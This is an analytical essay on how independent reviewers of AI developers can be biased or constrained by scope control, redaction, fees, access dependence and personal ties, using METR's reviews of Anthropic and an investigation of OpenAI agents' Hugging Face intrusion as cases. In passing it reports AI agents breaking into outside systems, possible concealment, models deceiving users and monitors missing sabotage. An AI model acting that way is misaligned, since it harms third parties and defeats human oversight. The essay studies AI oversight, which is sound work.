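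Otzipka and Volbert's experiment had 159 participants, all with some training in assessing credibility and more than half of them still students. Each participant acted for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, read an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the allegation was to be true. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.060). The groups did differ in which evidence they called most important (*p* = 0.047), and the defence group chose more points against the witness than the group acting for the alleged victim's lawyer did.

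Both results are so close to the conventional cut-off of 0.05 that neither is strong evidence. The defence group's credibility ratings averaged about 7 points below those of the victim's lawyer's group, a *d* of about 0.4. That is smaller than the PCL-R effects and compatible with anything from almost no effect to a substantial one. The participants also had less at stake than Murrie's, since they did the task online, typically in about half an hour, for a €5 or €7 voucher.

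Short did find the allegiance effect in an experiment with 82 participants who judged whether police had coerced a suspect. But participants on each side had also read that side's legal materials, so they may simply have found the arguments persuasive.

The allegiance effect is therefore real in at least some settings, but its size varies widely. The 2013 experiment is still the strongest single test because it used experienced professionals who thought the work was genuine. Its largest effect was a *d* of 0.85, which is a poor estimate of the effect in other settings.

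### From expert witnesses to AI reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the allegiance effect among auditors of AI developers. Any estimate has to come from other professions, which are only loosely comparable.

Unlike an expert witness in a contested case, an AI reviewer usually faces no opposing expert, and may feel less like part of a team. But the auditors in Moore's experiment had no opponent either, and they still leaned modestly towards the company that had supposedly hired them. The lack of an opponent also removes a safeguard. A judge who hears conflicting scores from two psychologists at least learns that the question is open, whereas the reader of an AI review often has only one report.

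AI reviews vary in how much judgment they require. Counting how many hacking tasks a model completed is closer to the Static-99R, though even counting involves some discretion, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.4. Deciding whether a developer's monitoring would catch a model that was sabotaging its work is closer to the PCL-R, but with much less guidance on scoring. If McAuliff and Arter's result carries over, allegiance should matter least when a model fails a test blatantly and most when the evidence is mixed, which is when readers most need an outsider's judgment.

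Reviewers may also tend to overstate dangers. McAuliff and Arter's experts focused on flaws whichever side had approached them, perhaps because a single flaw is easier to point to than general soundness. People who choose to work on AI dangers may expect to find them, and a frightening result attracts more attention than a dull one. An allegiance effect could still operate on such reviewers, making them overstate a danger less when the developer hires them and so bringing them closer to the truth. Murrie's experiment showed that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right. Evidence of allegiance among AI reviewers would therefore not by itself prove that their published findings are too favourable to developers.

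Longer contact with the client might strengthen the effect, as Murrie's team expected. Their experts met a lawyer for 15 minutes, while AI reviewers can spend weeks in discussion with a developer's staff, and embedded evaluators work among them. Moore's comparison of strangers with acquaintances gives this idea little support, but a few minutes of small talk is a poor proxy for months in the same office. Working in teams won't help much if everyone on the team has the same client, because averaging several opinions reduces random error but not shared bias.

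A version of the 2013 experiment could measure this effect in AI audits. Researchers would give reviewers of AI systems the same test transcripts and the same draft safety report, and randomly tell each one that the client was either the developer or a government. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5, they would need about 128 reviewers, a large share of the few hundred people who work at the field's nonprofits and government institutes. Boccaccini said of his own participants, "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," so the deception would probably work only once.

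An experiment using real reviews would avoid the need for deception. A developer and a government institute could each commission a review of the same model, with two qualified teams randomly assigned between them. A single pair of reviews could show only that two teams disagreed, so the experiment would need many models to produce a meaningful average difference between the clients.

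## Scope control: what the developer lets a reviewer examine and publish

Working for one side can change how an expert judges the evidence. A developer can also influence a finding through scope control, which is the client's power to set which questions, systems, dates, data and methods a review covers, and therefore which evidence the reviewer sees. If the developer controls publication too, it can also shape what is published. Both powers work just as well on an unbiased reviewer, because neither depends on swaying the reviewer's judgment.

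Suppose a developer knows that its newest model sometimes deceives users during tasks that last several hours. It asks a reviewer to test the previous model on tasks of up to 30 minutes. The reviewer finds no deception and publishes an accurate report that states the model, task length and method. The developer then announces that an independent review found no deception. The announcement is also true, but most people who read it will wrongly believe that the newest model doesn't deceive users.

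A careful reader of the full report could avoid the mistake because the reviewer stated the limits. Readers lack that protection if the reviewer doesn't know about a limit or isn't free to mention it.

### Eight levers

A developer can narrow a review in at least eight ways. Each row of this table gives a statement that could be true and a fact that would change how a reader interprets it.

| Lever | A true statement | What readers may not learn |
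|---|---|---|
| Questions | The model gave no useful help with biological weapons | Nobody tested its hacking ability |
| Dates | No serious incident occurred from March to May | One occurred in June |
| System version | The April version passed every test | Customers use the July version |
| Data selection | None of 500 transcripts showed deception | The developer chose the 500 |
| Time | Two days of testing found no way past the safeguards | Attackers will have months |
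| Tools | The model's answers revealed no hidden aim | The reviewer could not see its chain of thought |
| Redaction | The published evidence supports the conclusion | The developer removed the evidence against it |
| Veto | Every published review was favourable | The developer stopped two others |

Limits on a review's scope are not suspicious in themselves, because nobody can review everything. A reviewer has to stop at some date and test a particular version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and gives a conclusion about the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. That 16-week gap is long in this field, but a review of that depth takes time.

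Data selection is the hardest limit for readers to notice, and the developer may not notice it either. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote during a task, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It found three. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of relevant transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the mistake and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious. If Anthropic had sent METR only the transcripts from its first search, METR could have truthfully reported finding only three incidents.

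### The arithmetic of coverage

To see how much the choice of scope can matter, suppose an AI system has at most one serious fault, which could lie in any of ten areas. Two risky areas each account for 25% of the chance of a fault, and the other eight account for 6.25% each. A reviewer has time to cover six areas, detects 80% of the faults in them, and never reports a fault that isn't there.

If the reviewer picks six areas at random, there is a 60% chance that the fault is in one of them, so the reviewer finds it 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. If the developer rules out the two risky areas, the chance that the fault is in one of the reviewer's six areas falls to 6 × 6.25% = 37.5%, and the reviewer finds it 0.375 × 0.8 = 30% of the time.

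Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 such systems have a fault. Random coverage exposes 144 of them, so 156 of the 856 systems with a clean report (18%) are faulty. Coverage that leaves out the risky areas exposes only 90, so 210 of the 910 systems with a clean report (23%) are faulty.

| Six areas covered | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Both risky areas and four others | 60% | 15% |
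| Six at random | 48% | 18% |
| Six of the eight safer areas | 30% | 23% |

A clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to 23% even when the review excludes the two risky areas. But the drop comes entirely from the areas the reviewer covered. The chance of a fault in the two risky areas rises from 15% to 16.5%, because finding nothing elsewhere makes it slightly more likely that any fault lies there.

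A more skilful reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Even one who caught every fault in six of the safer areas would leave a 21% chance of a fault after a clean report, compared with 18% for the less skilful reviewer who examined areas chosen at random.

The gap between 18% and 23% is modest, but it grows the more the developer knows about where faults are likely. If the two risky areas accounted for 80% of the chance of a fault instead of half, excluding them would leave a 27% chance of a fault after a clean report, barely below the 30% before the review. If developers always knew about their faults and always excluded the right area, reviewers would find nothing and a clean report would be worthless.

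Disclosing the exclusion allows readers who know that those areas are risky to correct their estimate from 18% to 23%, but finding more faults requires wider coverage.

### The scope of the Hugging Face investigation

One of the best-documented examples of scope control is the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which models under internal test broke into another company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes both the findings and the terms of the work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. They agreed on the scope with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published on 26 August.

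OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI software repository on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's own account and the transcripts both support the end date. Only OpenAI's statement supports the start date, because checking it was out of scope. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

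Seven questions were in scope:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the hacking benchmark they were working on contribute to the misbehaviour?

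On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a post on the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such an incident should answer. The first six questions on this list closely match questions in that post. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a fair question, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The investigators did not examine three topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could not look into whether the agents had attacked anyone else through the same channel.

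The dates OpenAI set for the review also excluded two problems it reported in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference: related misbehaviour in training since May, and the continued compromise of its own infrastructure after 13 July.

A government deciding how to respond to the incident would probably ask first whether it could happen again and whether the fixes would work, but both questions were out of scope. The investigators could hardly have answered them properly in a few days, and a narrow investigation with clear limits is better than a broad, shallow one. Still, the limits left the public relying on OpenAI for the rest. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the outside investigation, but the investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was also out of scope.

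### Access during the six days

The investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices came in three visits. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, which was unreleased. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented any experiment on how the model would behave in other circumstances. The investigators would have struggled to answer that question even if it had been in scope.

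The reviewers also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems. They had to ask for it, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

The final dataset held over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the three investigators could not read it all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for most of the reading. OpenAI's limit on usage determined how much evidence they could get through in a day. The limit began at 40 million tokens a minute, and at the investigators' request, OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. OpenAI also gave them a version of the model without filters on hacking content, because the filters had interfered with the analysis.

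Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the risks of this method. The model made errors they were slow to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A reviewer using its own tools would at least not have to rely on one of the systems under investigation.

### From 285 transcripts to about 1,300

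On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. During the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities involved.

This is a reasonable way to find an attack, but it mostly returns transcripts from agents that took part. It can't reliably show how many others knew about the attack and stayed out, or what else the agents were doing at the time. Someone with only these transcripts could describe each step of the attack accurately and still badly misjudge what share of the agents joined it or how much of their activity it made up.

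In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators questioned how the company had built the dataset, and in their second they noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for every agent that had used the agents' main message board between 7 and 13 July. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts, so the earlier visits had covered less than a quarter of the final data.

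The investigators could now test for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI's search had missed many agents, many of the messages would have had no matching transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

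OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test was not fully independent of the company. But to hide an agent, OpenAI would have had to remove it from both, which is much harder than leaving it out of one.

Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report significantly. At least one revision corrected a mistake. They had thought a recurring term in the data referred to a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They could not repeat some earlier experiments on the full dataset, so those results may leave out relevant events.

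If the work had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had to write about transcripts without knowing how OpenAI had chosen them. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the decision was OpenAI's, and a less willing developer could have accepted their draft without doing so.

### Redaction and the wording of the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It let them publish at most 30 direct quotations from the models' chains of thought. Their private report to the company had contained over 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of a method to protect its intellectual property.

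The published report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the reviewer declares whether the client removed anything important. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has a nearly identical statement covering all four.

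These statements are useful but narrower than they appear. They cover only information that was important to the reviewer's conclusions, and those conclusions are limited to the questions in scope. OpenAI could have removed a damning detail about its safeguards without making the statement false, because the investigators drew no conclusions about safeguards.

Readers learn more when a reviewer lists what was redacted. Lucas Sato of METR did this in a forum comment about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. The redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust him on that, but they can judge whether the items sound like trade secrets.

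Besides influencing the redactions in the Hugging Face report, OpenAI commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They admit that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" as they wrote and edited the report and negotiated its redactions, but say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

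This is direct evidence that access dependence affected a real AI review. The investigators did well to disclose it, and their motive was partly public-spirited, since a harsh report might have led to fewer investigations later. But reviewers will have the same reason to soften every report. The investigators also don't say which judgment calls they mean, so readers can't tell which passages to treat with more caution.

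Their assurance about the conclusions deserves only some weight. The agents in Moore's experiments also sensed some bias in themselves but greatly underestimated it. Changes of emphasis can matter even if every finding is correct, as the mismatch between results and conclusions in industry-funded drug studies suggests.

Scope limits also tend to become less clear as people pass findings on. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, lists the main exclusions clearly. But the social media thread reproduced there gives the period OpenAI put in scope as 7 to 13 July, when it actually began on 26 June. The error is harmless because almost all the data came from the shorter period, but it shows that even the people who did the work can easily misstate the scope when they summarize it.

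### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since 2025, so one can see how the terms between a single reviewer and developer changed.

METR had the unredacted drafts in the 2025 pilot, so it knew exactly what the public would not see. It followed up on the arguments, obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and discussed the redactions in its review. METR and the developer both revised their texts several times.

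In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised version that METR had received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic's public update to match the revised version in content, and promised another review if the update contained changes that affected METR's opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could get a favourable review of one text and publish another. METR (2026) also lists the non-public evidence behind the review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

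In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks from automated AI research and published its finding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then gave METR a confidential supplement that included an internal review and some results from its internal monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes this evidence into account, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

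Anthropic held much stronger rights over the review that METR published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes to wording and method after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

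The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Anthropic let this criticism be published, which is good evidence that it was not using its veto to suppress criticism in this case. But readers only get such evidence from reviews the developer did not block, and they may never learn that a blocked review existed. Even an unused veto can affect what a reviewer writes, because the reviewer knows the developer has it.

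Anthropic announced new terms before this review appeared. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, it promises METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun work before the announcement, so the older terms applied to them.

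The new terms produced a much deeper review, but much less of its evidence was made public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

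Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

| METR's review | What METR saw | What readers learned about control of the text |
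|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot | Drafts with and without redactions, plus further non-public evidence | METR covered Anthropic's redactions and described the process |
| March 2026 | The report with five redacted passages restored, plus other non-public evidence | METR listed that evidence and the differences between two versions |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither |
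| 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data, with about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Redactions increased between 20 October and 5 November, but that doesn't by itself show that Anthropic became more secretive. The October reviewers had worked from a single document, so they had little confidential information to reveal. The deeper a reviewer's access, the more of its evidence is likely to be confidential. The November terms were better in most respects. Anthropic could no longer remove whatever it liked, it had given up its veto, and METR's conclusions rested on far more evidence.

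The contrast also makes METR's redaction statements more credible. Because METR declared in November that something important was missing, readers have less reason to suspect that a statement declaring the opposite is a formality.

### Secrecy and selective disclosure

Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding evidence. It argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish what they can along with their reasoned conclusions. It told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A study of how AI speeds up AI research would naturally contain such information, and helping rivals go faster could be dangerous.

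Strong evidence that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research would be useful to a rival and alarming to a regulator. A company acting in good faith could therefore redact many of the same passages as one hiding a problem.

In two cases, METR found that Anthropic's private material was less reassuring than its public report. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote in October that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

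The other case concerns a phrase in Anthropic's public August report, which said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential text was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

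Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate and may well have been true, but it made the company sound more certain than it was on an important point. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

These cases show why somebody outside the company needs to compare the private version with the public one. But two cases don't prove that Anthropic redacts selectively. METR had more reason to mention a mismatch than a match, and Anthropic allowed it to publish both cases.

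METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Readers can't use METR's best evidence to narrow that range because the November redactions hide it.

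Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He reads METR as hinting that the unredacted case for its conclusions is stronger than the public one, and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, a fear of helping rivals, is a weak objection to this proposal because it justifies keeping evidence from the public but not from a government body that can keep it confidential.

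A more basic objection to relying on evaluators' conclusions comes from Cotra (2026), who argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to simply "verify" a company's claims. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. On this view, the wider research community needs to see the evidence to develop proper standards.

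METR's November assessment supports Cotra's concern. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. The public therefore got one reading of it, from a team Anthropic had chosen. Another qualified team might have read it differently, which is a good reason to let a second one see it. That team, or a congressional committee, could at least use METR's table of redacted evidence to work out what to ask for.

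## Fees, access and personal ties: what an AI reviewer depends on

A reviewer that needs something from the developer has a reason to accept a narrow scope or soften its wording. It may need the developer's fees. Even if it takes no fee, it may rely on the developer's goodwill for access to models, data and staff (access dependence). Its employees may also have friends, partners or former colleagues at the company. A reviewer can be free of one of these ties and not the others, so a statement that it took no payment does not rule out access dependence or personal ties.

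### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

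Anthropic itself will pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer funding from a pooled fund or a government, but no such arrangement exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this in the announcement, but the admission doesn't change Accenture's incentives.

The money is probably minor for Accenture as a whole. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Accenture's subsidiary Faculty will lead the evaluations, and Faculty's evaluation business may depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture does.

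Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. TechInformed reported that the two companies had already formed a joint business group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc describes Accenture's deployment of that tool as the largest. The companies also agreed to fund a centre inside Accenture where they would design AI products for particular industries. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the models it will evaluate. A report that Claude was unsafe could put those clients off and raise awkward questions about systems Accenture has already installed.

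A big customer such as Accenture has a reason to look for faults, because a dangerous model could damage its own operations. But it could protect those operations by telling Anthropic about a fault privately, so as a customer it has less reason to publish what it finds.

In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. It is harder to argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic operationally, because tens of thousands of its developers write code with Claude.

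### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Readers of the Accenture announcement knew from the first day who was paying, unlike readers of an earlier project, FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding.

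Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them.

Epoch AI describes its role as informing the public with trustworthy data, but for about six weeks the public lacked a fact it needed to judge how far to trust the benchmark. None of this proves that the benchmark favoured OpenAI. Still, late disclosure can damage trust even in sound work, because readers start to wonder what else the contract covers.

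### Donations and free tokens

Most of METR's funding comes from donations by foundations, pooled funds and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A developer therefore can't punish METR for a bad review by cutting its funding.

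The rule on employees would not cover a donor who owned shares in a developer but worked elsewhere. Outsiders would struggle to identify such a donor because private companies rarely publish full lists of their shareholders.

METR does accept free tokens, and they can be worth a lot. Thieves once stole a key to METR's account with a developer and used about $600,000 of free credits, valued at commercial prices, over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. That figure measures the thieves' usage, not METR's normal usage, but METR's allowance must have been large to cover it.

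Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so a reviewer that refuses cash but accepts tokens is not financially independent. This is true of only some of the tokens. Those METR spends on testing a developer's model are no more a fee than the electricity an inspector uses in a factory. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and these are a subsidy because it would otherwise have to fund that use from donations. METR could end the subsidy by paying the normal price for everything except the reviews themselves, though this might be expensive.

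Paying would not make METR independent of the developers, however, because it also needs to test models that are not yet on sale.

### Why an unpaid reviewer can still fear exclusion

A reviewer that loses a fee can look for another client or donor, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models, internal records and staff. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, exclusion by one would also end a large part of a specialised reviewer's work.

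The risk of exclusion affects even a reviewer that cares only about informing the public. Suppose each of its reviews gives the public 100 units of useful information, of which one unflattering passage supplies 5, and it expects to review the same developer ten more times. Publishing the passage gains 5 units but risks losing 1,000 from future reviews. Leaving it out is better if publishing it would raise the chance of exclusion by more than 0.5 percentage points. Nobody can reliably estimate a chance that small, so leaving the passage out will often seem wise.

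The calculation leaves out two reasons for a reviewer to be bolder. If the reviewer drops such passages every time and readers find out, they will trust the other 95 units less. A developer that expelled a reviewer over a fair criticism would also attract bad publicity, particularly if it had publicly promised access.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on the companies for access shaped its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, affecting both the design and smaller decisions. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details that METR did not consider important enough to mention in its redaction statement.

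If companies can leave the exercise unannounced, readers can't tell whether others started and dropped out. But METR kept control of the final text in one important respect, because it didn't ask the companies to approve the draft. It sent them the draft as notice a week before publication, then made minor edits and additions.

Anthropic's conduct so far gives METR some grounds for confidence. By October it had given METR's staff much deeper access, despite METR's critical review in May. But this is one developer over a few months, and if a harsh review had ended such a relationship, the public might never have learned of it.

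### Friends, colleagues and a shared office

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. In an essay published in September 2026, Gyges quotes both disclosures and uses them to argue that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators such as METR, and cited as a precedent the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank supervisor works for the state and has legal powers, while Anthropic can remove METR at any time. Gyges adds that accountants would have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their managers had that sort of history with the client's managers. Gyges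 thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under such a standard.

The point about legal powers is correct, and METR can't fix that problem through good conduct. The point about friendships is harder to assess because METR's disclosure shows that ties exist, but not how close they are or whether the people who have them work on reviews of their friends' employers. For example, a friendship with someone in Anthropic's sales department would matter less than a marriage to someone who wrote the risk report.

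METR's promise to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove is sensible, but METR decides what counts as a conflict and which ones it can remove. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts and publish the result. This would be fairly cheap and would replace a general statement about "some" staff with a finding about the people who write the reviews.

METR's harsh October review of Anthropic's risk report, published about five weeks after the essay appeared, is the best available evidence against the charge that METR cannot criticise Anthropic. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, and nobody can know whether a team without personal ties to Anthropic would have agreed too.

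Gyges also argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so most of its employees could in principle contribute to evaluations, but they would still be far outnumbered.

Embedding reviewers in a company will probably create more ties. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees at Anthropic use the company's equipment and workspace. They will also eat lunch with the people whose work they assess.

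### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A reviewer also needs the developer's employees to talk to it, including those it has no ties with. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how precarious their cooperation can be.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The report said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

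OpenAI defended the dismissals publicly on 9 October, after the three posted a letter to its safety oversight groups. It said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News'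 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have been responsible for talking to METR and still have broken a rule about what to share or how. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Korbak's statement about METR concerns his own case and doesn't establish that the other two lost their jobs for the same reason.

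What the remaining employees believe matters a great deal for future reviews. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. Employees who don't know which rule the dismissed employees broke can't be sure what is safe to tell METR, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

A reviewer learns from interviews which documents to ask for, which experiments went badly and where the official account leaves something out. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers during the Hugging Face investigation. Suppose each of nine employees has a 20% chance of knowing about an undisclosed problem, and half of those who know would mention it. Each interview then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and all nine together have a 61% chance, if the employees' knowledge and willingness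 to talk are independent. If fear reduces the share who would mention it from a half to a tenth, the combined chance falls to 17%.

The reviewer would probably not notice the difference, because a frightened employee and one who knows nothing can give the same answer. The published report would list nine interviews in both cases. Wijk and colleagues found the OpenAI researchers forthcoming, but published that finding in August, before the dismissals.

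An embedded evaluator who can search internal records relies less on what people volunteer, but usually still needs someone to explain what the records mean. A written rule on what employees may tell a reviewer would protect both the employees and the company's secrets, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

### Expertise against independence

Some of these ties may be unavoidable. People learn to evaluate frontier models by working with them, and many of the people who know how are employed by the companies that build them. Anthropic told NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, that the talent for attacking models to expose their flaws was inside private AI labs. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says that to assess developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers,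 and so has to compete with them on pay.

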